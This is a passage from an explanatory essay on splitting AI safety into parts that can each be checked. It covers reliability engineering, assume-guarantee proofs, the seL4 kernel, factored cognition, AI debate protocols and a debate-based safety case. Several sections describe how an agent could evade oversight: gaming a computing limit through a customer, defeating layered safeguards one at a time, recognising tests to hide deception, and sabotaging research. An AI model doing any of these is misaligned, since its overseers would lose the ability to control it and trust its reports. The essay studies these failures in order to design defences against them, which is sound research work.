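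The domains may also interact. An agent with a strict limit on its own computing might obey that limit but persuade a customer to buy more computers on its behalf. The people who wrote the computing rules and the people who wrote the sales rules would each have to anticipate this.

Achiam later led OpenAI's mission alignment team. The company has since disbanded the team, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists Achiam among those who have left the company.

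### Byrnes's answer

Byrnes wrote his post partly as a reply to Achiam. He doesn't claim to be an expert on high-reliability engineering, since he worked on early designs while colleagues built the devices that could not be allowed to fail. He describes what those colleagues did roughly as follows:

1. They know exactly what the device should do in every situation that matters.
2. They know the conditions it will face, including temperatures, loads, vibrations and people trying to sabotage it.
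3. They understand it well enough to predict its overall performance from the tolerances and failure rates of its components.
4. They compare these predictions with simulations and laboratory tests. The tests produce many measurements instead of a simple pass or fail, because a mismatch can reveal something that the model leaves out.
5. They test the complete device under realistic conditions and compare those measurements with the predictions too.
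6. They inspect and test at every stage of assembly, and check both that the code matches its specification and that the specification matches what users need.
7. They work with competent people who care about getting things right when nobody is watching, and their organizations and suppliers investigate faults and near misses.

Engineers need the first three practices to make a composition claim, and they can use the next two to find out if it is wrong. AI companies also test a great deal. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes evaluations that often start from a model of a particular threat and continue throughout training and deployment. These evaluations can reveal dangerous abilities, but a test can expose a mistake in a theory of how the system works only if someone has such a theory and has used it to predict the result.

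Byrnes then asks how anyone could apply the first practice to artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means here a system as intelligent as the most capable people. Suppose its owner wants to make $250 billion and tells it to found and run a company, as Jeff Bezos did. When Bezos started Amazon in 1994, nobody could have written him instructions for every situation. Amazon later built a large cloud computing business, but in 1994 no one knew how to run one because the idea did not exist.

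An AGI in Bezos's place would use plans and methods that nobody has thought of yet. It would judge its progress by intuitions that a person would need years to acquire, and it would make too many decisions too quickly for people to check. These are also the reasons it would be so valuable, since people would have little need for it if they could write down in advance everything it should do.

Byrnes still thinks developers need the practices. Developers can run some tests safely, but at some point AGIs will operate freely around the world and have a chance to take power irreversibly. The AGIs' decisions then have to be acceptable the first time, just as the solar probe's sensors had to work the first time. He calls the seven practices "the bare minimum" for making such a task very difficult instead of hopeless. He guesses that the specification would have to describe the AGI's motives or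 disposition instead of its actions, and says he doesn't know how to write or test it. He also thinks AI companies lack the ability, culture and time to work this way, and mostly lack the desire. He thinks Achiam was right to value the practices but should have directed his criticism at OpenAI and its competitors.

### Rules about what the agent must not do

The Bezos example shows that people can't specify an agent's actions, but they might still be able to specify limits on them. A commenter on the post points out that the law already limits what the human Bezos may do. Another suggests using Leveson's methods to specify only the outcomes to avoid. For example, if lightning must never hit a device, the design should prevent the device from being outdoors in a thunderstorm.

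Byrnes answers that nobody has the deep understanding needed to guarantee that an AGI will follow even the rule "don't break the law". A clever AGI that obeys only the letter of a list of prohibitions will find loopholes, however long the list. If developers can make it obey the spirit of the list, the single rule "Don't do bad things" would be enough.

The loophole argument is convincing for an agent that wants something the rules prevent it from getting. The other half of the answer is less convincing, because even a willing agent may need to know what people have decided where reasonable people disagree. Another commenter notes that much of the safety work on products like ChatGPT is writing a long document about how the model should behave, for example when someone asks for medical advice or help with a bioweapon. A long specification can therefore help with one part of the control problem,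 telling the agent what people want. It doesn't help much with getting the agent to care, which is the part Byrnes's objection is about.

### Reliable parts in unfamiliar conditions

One commenter thinks Byrnes has chosen too large a scale. Vehicle engineers make cars reliable without first solving every problem that cars cause for society. AI developers could likewise start with narrow tasks, such as making a single run of a language model resist certain kinds of hacks 99.99 percent of the time. That would not solve the problems of large systems made of many models, but it might be a big part of the solution.

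Byrnes replies that this is like engineering a car for a warm, dry indoor track at under 10 kilometres per hour. A car that is 99.99 percent reliable there might be 10 percent reliable, or not reliable at all, at high speed in cold rain. He distinguishes reliability, doing a specific thing dependably in a specific situation, from robustness, continuing to do it when the situation changes. He accepts that developers can make language models very reliable, but notes that nobody has made one that users cannot jailbreak, or trick into ignoring its rules. The difference between the conditions of testing and those of use is called distribution shift, and it can cause failures whether there is one car or a million.

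Even without a distribution shift, 99.99 percent reliability may be too low. If an agent's work takes 10,000 runs of the model and failures are independent, the chance that at least one run fails is about 63 percent. The commenter's proposal is still worthwhile, because developers can find and fix failures under known conditions, and a part that often fails under those conditions is a poor basis for a larger system. However, the proposal cannot provide the bound on the failure rate under new conditions that a safety case would need.

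Byrnes thinks developers can't avoid large shifts by improving AI gradually and correcting mistakes as they go. He argues that at some point there will be millions of very capable AGIs that learn continually, coordinate with one another and can transform the world, and that no safe test environment will resemble that. He compares gradual testing to checking whether a nuclear bomb will ignite the atmosphere by exploding a bomb with a tenth of the planned yield, then one with two-tenths, and so on, when each smaller explosion shows only that the yield needed for ignition is higher.

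Some scientists on the Manhattan Project worried about igniting the atmosphere. According to the engineer published by MIRI, Arthur Compton decided he would leave the project if the probability was above three in a million, and the scientists could calculate it because they understood the physics. With such a theory, small tests are useful because people can check the theory against the measurements and then use it to predict the large case. Byrnes's comparison is therefore more an argument that gradual development needs a theory than an argument against developing gradually. The comparison also assumes that the dangerous change comes with little warning. If serious but survivable failures come first, developers can learn something from them even without a good theory.

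Another commenter expects a data centre full of AIs instead of a single ruler. If 99.9 percent of them have good goals, people could use redundancy to build a reliable system from unreliable parts, as engineers already do. This depends on whether the AIs fail independently. Copies of one neural network share any faults left by its training, just as the two guidance units on Ariane 5 shared their software.

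### Limits on power and computing

Another proposal does not require predicting what the agent will do. People may not know how an AGI will build its company, but they know it needs computers and electricity. A commenter on Byrnes's post suggests limiting these measurable resources and installing a switch, unconnected to any network, that cuts power to the data centre. The switch is far simpler than the agent, so engineers can specify it, test it and make it very reliable.

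Engineers already protect nuclear reactors by shutting them down when a few readings leave a safe range, which doesn't require modeling every detail inside the reactor. Bloomfield and Rushby compare this to monitoring an animal's health by its temperature and heart rate.

But the readings help only if they change when danger approaches. An overheating reactor core shows a rise in temperature, but an agent may use no more electricity to write a harmful plan than a harmless one. A limit on computing restricts how much an agent can think in a given time, but better algorithms would let it do more within the same limit. A power switch is useful only while the agent runs nowhere else and the people in charge are willing to use it. The commenter expects that people would know when they were approaching the point where they could no longer turn the agent off, but a more capable agent might be able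 to hide this from them.

The switch is a tractable part, because engineers can confirm it works without running the agent. The remaining difficulty is in the assumptions the switch's designers have to make about the network and the people.

### How safety engineers judge AI

The engineer published by MIRI in December 2025, who speaks only for himself, asks how his old industry would treat a machine with these risks. Refineries rank each risk by its probability and its consequences. The highest risk that well-run American companies routinely accept from a single source is roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of killing one person. They base their estimates on years of records and detailed models of what causes accidents, but there are no records of people building superintelligent machines. So he uses a 2023 survey in which the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI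 at 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording. Even 5 percent is more than 16,000 times Compton's limit.

That comparison is weak. The survey figure summarizes opinions and, as the engineer points out, covers a whole field rather than one project in one year. More importantly, he knows of no major AI company that has published an estimate of the risk remaining after its precautions. Without such an estimate, outsiders can't judge whether the precautions are sufficient.

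He also describes a problem with testing that refineries don't have, since a valve can't learn to pass inspections. Developers sometimes put an AI in a simulated situation where it could gain something by deceiving them. If it deceives them, they can see the failure and study it. But if they then train the AI until it passes, it may learn either to be honest or to recognize the test. In the second case, the training has only hidden the failure.

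Bloomfield and Rushby explain why developers struggle to apply the aviation method to AI. They divide the method into eight steps, from describing the environment to writing the safety case, which relies on the other seven. The sixth and seventh steps are specifying how the system works and verifying that it works that way. These are hard for learned systems in general, because engineers don't know enough about how such a system operates in a particular instance. For foundation models, the large models that companies adapt to many uses, the first five steps are hard as well, because the developer doesn't know the environment in which each customer will use the model.

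In 2024 they judged that the usual evaluation methods, such as random testing and having people try to make the model misbehave, gave "very low confidence". They compared developers who respond to a danger by adjusting the AI model itself to people who let a fox guard the henhouse. For critical systems they wanted failure rates such as one in a billion per hour, and they warned that nobody reaches these by trying harder with everyday methods. They did not conclude that the task is hopeless, and they recommended working through representative applications in detail, planning for recovery after failures, and surrounding the AI with separately built checks.

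People disagree about how much of aviation's practice AI companies should copy. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *high reliability orgs and ai companies* expects most of it not to transfer, because checklists suit well-understood fields. If companies import expensive practices that don't fit, their staff may get used to ignoring them. The contributor thinks a culture of reporting mistakes is worth copying, and a company could adopt one without being able to specify what its AI should do.

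### An agent that searches for gaps

All these difficulties would exist even if the agent had no wish to escape its restrictions. A capable agent might also search for weaknesses in those restrictions if they kept it from achieving a goal. A bridge can fail because the wind is stronger than the designer expected, but the wind does not adapt to the bridge's weaknesses. Computer security may therefore be a better model than bridge building, because security engineers expect attackers to look for whatever the specification missed.

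A failure probability means something different when an agent can search for plans that its safeguards will miss. Suppose two safeguards examine an agent's plans, each misses one harmful plan in a thousand, and their mistakes are independent. If harmful plans arise by accident, one in a million gets past both. But an agent that could predict the safeguards' verdicts and considered ten million harmful plans would expect to find ten that pass. The safeguards would offer almost no protection against that agent, even though their error rates would be the same.

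However, the agent would have to know which plans pass. If it can find out only by submitting them, and people shut it down after the first refusal, its chance is still one in a million. If it can keep trying and can see each safeguard's result separately, it is like the thief in Simon's example, who hears each dial click. It can find a way past the first safeguard in about a thousand tries and a way past the second in about another thousand, and it can defeat both if it can combine the two. So separating the safeguards to help people test each one can also help an agent defeat them one at a time.

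An agent that searches for weaknesses also weakens the usual reasons for adding safeguards. If it can escape through any of ten openings, closing nine reduces accidental escapes but may do little against an agent that chooses the tenth. Adding barriers in series helps only if the agent can't find a plan that gets past all of them. If it can, the agent is a common cause of failure, even if the safeguards were designed to share nothing else.

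Interfaces also become harder to specify, because an attacker can use effects that the designers never considered part of the interface. In 2014 researchers showed that a program could alter data it had no permission to change, by reading neighbouring rows of memory cells many thousands of times in quick succession. Programs seldom do this in normal use. A year later, researchers at Google used the effect to give an ordinary program control of a whole computer.

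Security engineers divide their systems, often successfully. They give each program as few permissions as possible, so that a compromised one can do limited harm. Cryptographers prove that anyone who could break a certain protocol could also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe is too hard. Such a proof covers every strategy an attacker might try, within a stated limit on the attacker's computing power. A specification for part of the control problem would likewise have to hold whatever the agent does, not just in most of the cases testers thought of. People would also have to justify any limit they assumed on the agent's abilities, which is difficult when the agent is more capable than they are.

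Bloomfield and Rushby give an example of a safety argument with this strength. Some people fear that a civil nuclear reactor might explode like a bomb. The core does not contain enough fissile material for that, which is a better answer than a calculation showing that such an explosion is very unlikely. An agent without access to a dangerous tool might be safe in a similar way, as long as it can't obtain the tool or persuade someone else to use it.

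The security analogy is imperfect because security engineers don't create their attackers, whereas AI developers create the agent and may be able to build one that doesn't look for gaps. If they succeed, the safeguards need to catch only unintentional mistakes, and ordinary reliability engineering becomes much more relevant. That suggests dividing the control problem into giving the agent acceptable goals and building safeguards in case its goals are wrong. But the two parts are not independent. An agent with the wrong goals may recognize when it is being tested and behave well for that reason, so good test results don't justify designing the safeguards only for unintentional mistakes.

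## Proofs that a whole can be checked through its parts

Computer scientists have proved versions of the claim that a whole can be checked through its parts, first for programs and later for arguments between AI systems. The proofs specify what people must show about each part and what they must assume about the rest.

### Assume and guarantee

Program verification means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. Checking a large program all at once is often infeasible, because two components with a thousand states each can have a million combined states. Assume-guarantee reasoning lets engineers check one component at a time.

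The notation ⟨A⟩ M ⟨P⟩ means that any system that contains the component M and satisfies the assumption A also has the property P. The simplest rule, which *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013) sets out, has two premises:

1. ⟨A⟩ M₁ ⟨P⟩
2. ⟨true⟩ M₂ ⟨A⟩

These imply ⟨true⟩ M₁ ∥ M₂ ⟨P⟩, where M₁ ∥ M₂ is the two components running together and "true" means nothing is assumed.

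Suppose a hospital pump has a motor, M₁, and a controller, M₂, that sends the motor commands specifying how much of a drug to deliver. P is the requirement that a patient never receives more than 10 millilitres in any hour. A is the assumption that the controller's commands never add up to more than 10 millilitres in any hour. One team proves the first premise by showing that the motor never delivers more than each command specifies. Another team proves the second by showing that the controller records the commands from the last 60 minutes and withholds any new one that would take the total above 10 millilitres. Neither team needs to know how the other's component works, and the rule guarantees that the pump as a whole satisfies P.

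*Assume, Guarantee or Repair* (2022) proves a similar rule by contradiction. Suppose both premises hold but the pump still overdoses a patient in some run. By the second premise, the controller's commands always satisfy A, so they satisfy A in that run. The motor has then delivered an overdose in response to commands that satisfy A, which the first premise rules out.

The rule also works in the other direction. If the whole is safe, some assumption A makes both premises true, because engineers can use the complete description of M₂ as A. But this saves them no work, since a useful assumption has to be much smaller than M₂ and still strong enough to keep M₁ safe. Finding one by hand is difficult. So the theorem guarantees that a division exists but not that it makes the problem easier.

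The pump also shows that a correct proof doesn't guarantee safety if one of its assumptions is false. The controller measures its 60 minutes with a clock. If the clock runs at twice the proper speed, the controller allows 10 millilitres every half hour, and the patient can receive 20 in an hour. The engineers have really proved ⟨E⟩ M₂ ⟨A⟩, where E is the assumption that the clock is right, so their conclusion about the whole pump also depends on E. Similarly, the designers of Ariane 5's guidance software relied on a limit on horizontal speed that was true only of Ariane 4.

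Components that depend on each other need more care because proofs about them can become circular. Suppose two programs each guarantee to send a message after receiving one from the other. Both guarantees can be true while neither program ever sends anything. *Compositional Reasoning for Probabilistic Automata with Uncertainty* (2026) gives a rule for mutual dependence in systems that behave partly at random. Engineers can avoid circular reasoning by first proving a property of one component without assuming anything about the other. They then use that property to prove one about the second component, and use that result to prove more about the first.

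### A verified kernel

The best-known success of program verification is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small central program of an operating system that decides what memory and devices other programs may use. In 2009 an Australian team completed a computer-checked proof that the kernel's code always behaves as its specification requires. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, the kernel has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code (instructions written directly for the processor). The proof covered 7,500 of the lines of C and was 200,000 lines long, or about 27 lines for each line of C it covered. The whole project, including design and new tools, took about 25 person-years.

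The kernel matters for decomposition because it can force programs to interact weakly, by letting them affect one another only through approved channels. Simon, by contrast, looked for systems whose parts happen to interact weakly. With a kernel enforcing the separation, engineers can isolate a large amount of unverified code and verify only the small programs on which safety depends. Klein's *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems* proposes using seL4 in this way to obtain guarantees about systems of around a million lines.

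seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what could still go wrong. The main proof takes for granted that the assembly code is correct, that the hardware works, and that about 1,200 lines of start-up code leave the kernel in the right initial state. It also assumes that no device with direct memory access misbehaves. Such a device, which might be a network card, can write to memory without going through the processor. If its driver is faulty, the card can overwrite the kernel even though the kernel's own code contains no mistake. The attack that alters memory by repeatedly reading neighbouring rows gets around the proof too, because memory that changes in this way is not working as the proof assumes.

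Another proof shows that programs cannot leak secrets to one another through any channel included in the team's model of the hardware. The team knows that this model is incomplete, because one program may be able to infer another's secrets from how long operations take. Users may also expect things of the kernel that nobody has proved, according to seL4's summary of the proofs.

The proof is still useful despite these assumptions, because people have to trust only a short list that they can examine instead of thousands of lines of code. A verified kernel could stop an AI agent from reading certain files. But to be useful, the agent would still need some permitted way to communicate, and the proof would not cover what it might persuade people to do.

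AI may also make such proofs easier to produce. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a system that first tries to prove a statement directly. If this fails, a model sketches a proof with several intermediate claims, and the system tries to prove each one separately, dividing it again if necessary. Lean, a proof-checking program, can accept or reject each piece, so every sub-problem has the equivalent of Simon's click. But most questions about what a powerful agent should do can't be stated in Lean, so people have to judge the answers themselves.

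### People consulting copies of themselves

Factored cognition is the proposal that people could answer such questions by dividing them until each piece is easy. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano devised its idealized form, HCH, a recursive abbreviation for "humans consulting HCH". Suppose a person has one hour to decide whether a city should build a bridge. The person can send questions about the soil, traffic and cost to copies of themselves. Each copy also has an hour and can consult further copies, so nobody has to understand the whole problem.

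Christiano's method for approximating this with machine learning is iterated amplification, which *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes as automating and amplifying a baseline of human judgement. Developers train a model to imitate a person answering easy questions. They then let the person consult several copies of the model to answer harder questions, and train a new model to imitate the person and the copies working together. They repeat these last two steps many times.

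The composition claim for HCH is that if everyone answers correctly given correct answers to their sub-questions, the answer at the top is correct. But people make mistakes. If each person asks ten sub-questions and the tree has three levels below the top, it contains 1,111 people. If each person independently has a 1 percent chance of error, the chance that nobody errs is about 14 in a million. Adding the error probabilities gives no useful bound either, because the sum is about 11, and any probability is at most 1. The final answer may still be reliable, but only if it can be correct despite many individual mistakes.

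People can also divide the work of checking. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) compares a series of small checks with one check of the whole argument. Suppose a false claim must pass five small checks, each of which misses it at most 20 percent of the time, regardless of the earlier results. It then passes all five at most about 0.03 percent of the time. But a true claim must also pass every check, and if each wrongly rejects it 5 percent of the time, it passes all five only about 77 percent of the time. Each small check also gets only a share of the available effort, so dividing the work doesn't always help.

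*Factored Cognition*, a sequence of essays on the forum LessWrong, models these schemes formally, using a set of statements and a measure of how hard each is for a person to verify. An explanation of a statement consists of other statements that together imply it. Explaining those in turn produces a tree, and the explanation succeeds if the statements at the ends of its branches are all easy enough to verify. The sequence's hypothesis for an ideal debate is that the correct answer to every question has a tree of this kind.

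HCH needs something stronger, because a good tree may exist that nobody in HCH can find. The person at the top has to divide the question before understanding it. The sequence gives this as a reason to doubt that HCH could be superintelligent. Someone who studies a problem for years develops better concepts and better ways of dividing it, but each person in HCH has only an hour. Engineers who use assume-guarantee reasoning face a milder version of this difficulty when they look for a useful assumption.

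### Debate

In debate, the AI systems find the division themselves. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes that two AI systems, Alice and Bob, each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides who gave the most useful true information, and one debater wins exactly when the other loses. The hope is that each will expose the other's lies. The proposal depends on the claim that refuting a lie is easier than telling one successfully.

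To analyse this game, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm, one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. Without help, this judge can answer only questions in the class P, those that a polynomial-time algorithm can answer. If one AI supplies a solution for the judge to check, the judge can answer questions in NP. With two debaters and enough rounds, it can answer questions in PSPACE, which contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Experts believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP.

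The proof relies on a known fact about PSPACE. For every problem in it there is a polynomial-time judge H such that the answer to a question q is "yes" exactly when

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1.

This formula describes a debate. Alice chooses x₀, Bob replies with x₁, Alice replies with x₂, and so on. Alice can force a win if the formula is true, and Bob can if it is false, so the judge reaches the right answer if both play perfectly.

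Suppose Alice claims to know how many primes there are below 2^40. She must also give the count for each half of the range, and the two counts must add up to her total. If her total is wrong, at least one of these counts must be wrong too, and Bob points to one that is wrong. Alice then splits that half again. After 40 rounds they are arguing about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. The judge has done 40 additions and one primality test instead of about a trillion tests.

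In debate, the complete justification is an enormous tree, but the judge examines only one path through it. The judge can skip the other branches because Bob would have chosen one of them if it had contained a better objection. In HCH, by contrast, somebody has to answer every question that anyone asks.

The judge has to read even less than the original theorem suggests. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count how many bits (single yes-or-no values) of the question and the debate the judge must inspect. They prove that for any problem a polynomial-length debate can decide, this number needs to grow only with the logarithm of the question's length. In one version, Alice writes out every step of a calculation and Bob points to one step he says is wrong. The judge reads which step Bob chose and checks only that step. For a calculation on a circuit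 with a million logic gates, the judge reads about 23 bits.

Both theorems assume debaters with unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues stressed that their result was an analogy, since nobody expects machine learning to solve everything in PSPACE, and people are not polynomial-time algorithms. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) also objects that an account of oversight should centre on learning. Even if perfect play produces the truth, developers still have to train systems that play well enough.

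### Mistakes that neither side can find

In the debate about primes, Bob has to know which half of Alice's count is wrong. When his computing power is limited, he may know her conclusion is false but be unable to find the mistake. This is the obfuscated arguments problem, which the researcher Beth Barnes described in 2020 after it came up in debate trials between people.

The clearest example uses a very large number x that is the product of two secret primes. Alice claims that x is prime. She divides the numbers between 1 and x into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor of x. Bob can run the Miller–Rabin test, which quickly shows that x is not prime but does not reveal its factors. He therefore knows that at least one of Alice's ten claims is false. Neither he nor Alice knows which, because finding out would require locating a factor, and a common form of encryption relies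 on nobody being able to factor such numbers efficiently. If Bob guesses, he will almost certainly end up in a range where Alice's claim is true, and she will win.

In this case Bob could defend his answer by explaining the Miller–Rabin test. But a dishonest Alice could object that his explanation must contain a mistake that she can't find either. The judge would then need to distinguish a long, correct argument from a long argument with a well-hidden flaw. If one step in a 1,000-step argument is wrong, someone who checks ten steps at random has a 1 percent chance of finding it, so the argument will usually look correct. The same problem affects amplification, where the model may answer some questions in a tree wrongly and nobody can tell which ones.

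The judge could avoid the problem by accepting only arguments short enough to check completely, but *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI may reach a conclusion by a short calculation whose human-readable version is far too long to write out. The protocol in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) lets an honest debater with limited computing power win, but it requires the debaters to write out the complete argument. A software engineering agent would have to document every piece of code in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

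### Estimating where the mistake might be

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose a protocol in which Bob doesn't have to find the mistake. It works roughly as follows:

1. Alice, the prover, answers the question, and Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that the claim under discussion is true.
2. Alice divides the claim into subclaims, and Bob estimates how likely each is to be true.
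3. Alice says whether Bob's estimate for the original claim was too high or too low. She gains if his estimates for the subclaims show that she was right and loses if they show that she was wrong, in proportion to the size of the discrepancy.
4. Alice chooses one subclaim, and they repeat the process with it. In the last round a human judgement takes the place of Bob's estimates.

Suppose exactly one of q subclaims is false and neither debater can tell which. Bob can assign each a 1/q probability of being false. Alice will probably choose a true one, so his estimate will be off by only 1/q and she will gain very little. Bob can therefore win by being appropriately uncertain, even though he can't answer the question he lost on in the factoring example.

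But Bob could also use low estimates to attack a sound argument. To prevent this, an honest Alice needs a stable argument, in which small errors about the subclaims cause only small errors about the conclusion. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug found that it works, and the conclusion is that a majority did. The conclusion would be false only if at least a quarter of the favourable studies, or a sixth of all the studies, were wrong. This argument has a ρ of 4, however many studies there are. But if the conclusion depends on all q subclaims being true, ρ is q.

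According to the theorem, an honest Alice who can answer every subquestion correctly and has a ρ-stable argument can expect a payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) whatever Bob does, where d is the number of levels of division. For every strategy Alice could use, including those with unstable or obfuscated arguments, there is also a Bob who limits her average payoff to the fraction of questions she answers correctly, divided by ρ^(d+1), plus a small error. This Bob needs only moderately more computing power than Alice if she divides each claim into a small number of parts.

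So the protocol keeps Alice from benefiting from dishonesty even without stability. But people may have to reject a true answer if Alice has no stable argument for it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think it reasonable to distrust an argument that depends very precisely on many uncertain human judgements. Rejecting a true answer is safer than accepting a false one, but it may leave people without help on the questions where they need it most.

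The guarantee also covers average accuracy rather than individual questions. If training reaches a suitable equilibrium, Alice answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly, provided that the conditions on her knowledge and stability each fail on at most a fraction ε/ρ^(d+1) of them. With a ρ of 4 and five levels, guaranteeing 95 percent accuracy would require each condition to fail on at most about one question in 400,000. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but each step of its construction requires knowing the true answers, so developers could not carry it out and would have to hope that ordinary training finds him.

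The first version of the paper had an error in its main theorem because its definition of stability used the wrong kind of probability. Although the proof is short, its original authors missed the error. Three researchers who later joined the paper as authors found and corrected it, and the corrected version is dated July 2026.

### When division saves nothing

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice divides her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob can object that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, and if he is right, she loses. If he doesn't object, he chooses a subclaim at random, with probabilities that depend on how much each matters to the conclusion, and they continue with that subclaim. In the example of the drug studies, if Alice is wrong about the majority, Bob has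 at least a one in four chance of choosing a study she has described wrongly. If she says only 50 of the 99 studies were favourable, an error about one study could reverse the result, so Bob objects.

If Alice's original answer is wrong, a single debate exposes her with a probability of at least 1/ρ^d, where d is the number of levels in the tree of claims. Suppose each claim divides into 99 subclaims, ρ is 4 and there are five levels. The tree then has about 9.5 billion endpoints, but about 4,700 debates are enough to catch her with 99 percent probability. This guarantee holds for each individual question, and an honest debater's best strategy doesn't depend on what the other debater does.

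Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better under their assumptions. If the only way to use human judgement is to ask a human judge questions, and every endpoint requires a separate judgement, then reliably checking a given tree takes a number of judgements that grows as ρ^d. This holds even if an honest Bob helps the judge.

If every step of an argument must hold, ρ equals q, so the number of judgements is on the order of q^d, the size of the whole tree. Unless the debaters have some other way of finding the mistake, letting them choose where to look saves people almost no work. Many safety arguments have this form. For example, when a bound is obtained by adding the failure probabilities of ten parts, q and ρ are both ten. Such an argument can still be useful if it has few enough parts for people to check them all.

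To get around the limit, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and use debate only for claims that rest on a lot of imprecise evidence. A computer would check the long chains of reasoning, and people would judge the claims that a few errors would not overturn. Researchers can also look for methods that learn more from human judgement than its answers to separate questions, although nobody can inspect a person's judgement the way they can inspect computer code.

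*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) covers protocols in which a single AI, instead of two debaters, proves its answer to the judge. Well-known results about such protocols do not carry over to a judge whose reasoning nobody can inspect, so the paper restricts itself to calculations that are robust to errors in individual judgements. Debate is therefore not the only approach that requires a conclusion to survive small mistakes.

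### A world model, a specification and a verifier

A safe agent has to act safely in the real world as well as answer questions truthfully. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) divides the argument that an agent is safe into three parts. A world model describes how the environment behaves and what the agent's actions can cause. A safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier produces evidence that the agent satisfies the specification in the world model, ideally a proof, but otherwise a bound on the probability of failure.

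This is essentially the assume-guarantee rule. The agent is M₁, the real world is M₂, the specification is P and the world model is A. The verifier must establish the first premise, ⟨A⟩ M₁ ⟨P⟩. Rice's theorem rules out a verifier that decides every such question about every program, but a verifier can reject an agent whose safety it can't establish.

The second premise is that the real world behaves as the model allows. Nobody can prove this as engineers prove properties of a controller, because the world is not a program whose code we know. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* therefore asks for a world model that covers all future effects relevant to the specification and, where feasible, errs on the side of including too much. The model can leave out irrelevant details. If safety depends only on keeping a robot arm away from people, for instance, the model may need to describe the arm's possible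 movements but not the economy.

For a superintelligent agent, covering everything relevant conflicts with being able to prove anything. If the model allows the agent to discover any technology and persuade anyone of anything, it will almost always include some route to catastrophe, and the verifier will reject the agent. Excluding those possibilities may let the proof succeed, but someone then has to justify the exclusion. Dividing the problem this way is more promising for agents with narrow tasks and few ways to affect the world.

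*Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, concludes that accurate predictions are not enough to make a world model safe. An error in the agent's observations or memory can spread to its plans and actions, and can persist when the model learns from the results. A model might also predict well on average but be wrong about the rare event that matters for safety. Because it may become inaccurate after deployment, its developers would have to keep justifying the second premise.

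*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes making that easier by having agents learn predictive models together with simpler symbolic versions that a verifier can analyse. It cites earlier work in which researchers could measure how far such a simplification departs from the environment. People could then include the model's error in the guarantee, but the guarantee would cover only the conditions in which they had measured that error.

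### A safety case based on debate

The UK AI Security Institute takes a different approach in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025). The sketch concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. Developers would train the agent through debate to be honest and would continue training it while it worked. The argument rests on four claims:

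1. The agent has become good at the debate game.
2. An agent that is good at the game is mostly honest.
3. The agent will not become much less honest during deployment.
4. The agent works in a setting that can tolerate some errors.

The sketch requires a "side-claim" whenever several subclaims support a larger claim without logically implying it. The side-claim explains why the subclaims are sufficient, which amounts to writing down the composition claim at each level.

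Several premises remain open. The second claim requires a solution to the obfuscated arguments problem, which prover-estimator debate solves only for questions with stable arguments. It also requires good human judgements. If people consistently make the same mistake, debate may train the agent to exploit it. The first claim requires evidence that the agent tried a wide enough range of behaviour during training, which the sketch calls exploration guarantees. Otherwise the agent could resist change by never giving the answers that training would reward. The sketch concludes that its argument is "not strong with current techniques".

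*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes this line of research for borrowing the term "safety case" while departing from established practice. Engineers in safety-critical industries use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards, whereas alignment safety cases have mostly aimed to justify a finished system at deployment. The criticism is fair insofar as developers who wait until the end may find a missing premise when the design is expensive to change. But the institute's sketch was partly a way to find out what research is still needed, and it produced a list of open problems before anyone relied on the argument.

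The fourth claim limits what the sketch could show even if researchers solved those problems. A mostly honest agent that makes many decisions will be dishonest in some of them. In ordinary research, colleagues may catch many of the resulting errors, and a single false result is seldom disastrous. But if one wrong decision could cause a catastrophe, people would need a bound on the worst case, which training an agent to be mostly honest does not provide.

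## Experiments on dividing hard problems

The proofs about debate and about people consulting copies of themselves assume that someone can find a good way to divide the question. Experiments can show how often people and AI models find one, and what they lose by working on the pieces separately.

### Relay programming

By the end of 2018 Ought, a research organization that studied factored cognition, had two web apps for such experiments. According to Ought's *2018 12 31 progress update* (2018), people used Mosaic to answer questions by splitting them recursively into sub-questions. Relay imposed no such structure, because Ought wanted to see how people would divide a problem on their own.

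In a relay, a programmer works on a mathematical puzzle for five or ten minutes, writes notes in a shared document and hands over to the next programmer, who has only the puzzle and the notes. The puzzles came from Project Euler, a website of problems that people solve by writing short programs. An early proposal for the relay used the puzzle of finding the smallest cube number whose digits can be rearranged to make exactly five cubes, counting itself. The programmer who made the proposal expected to need several hours to solve this puzzle alone and to make almost no progress in ten minutes.

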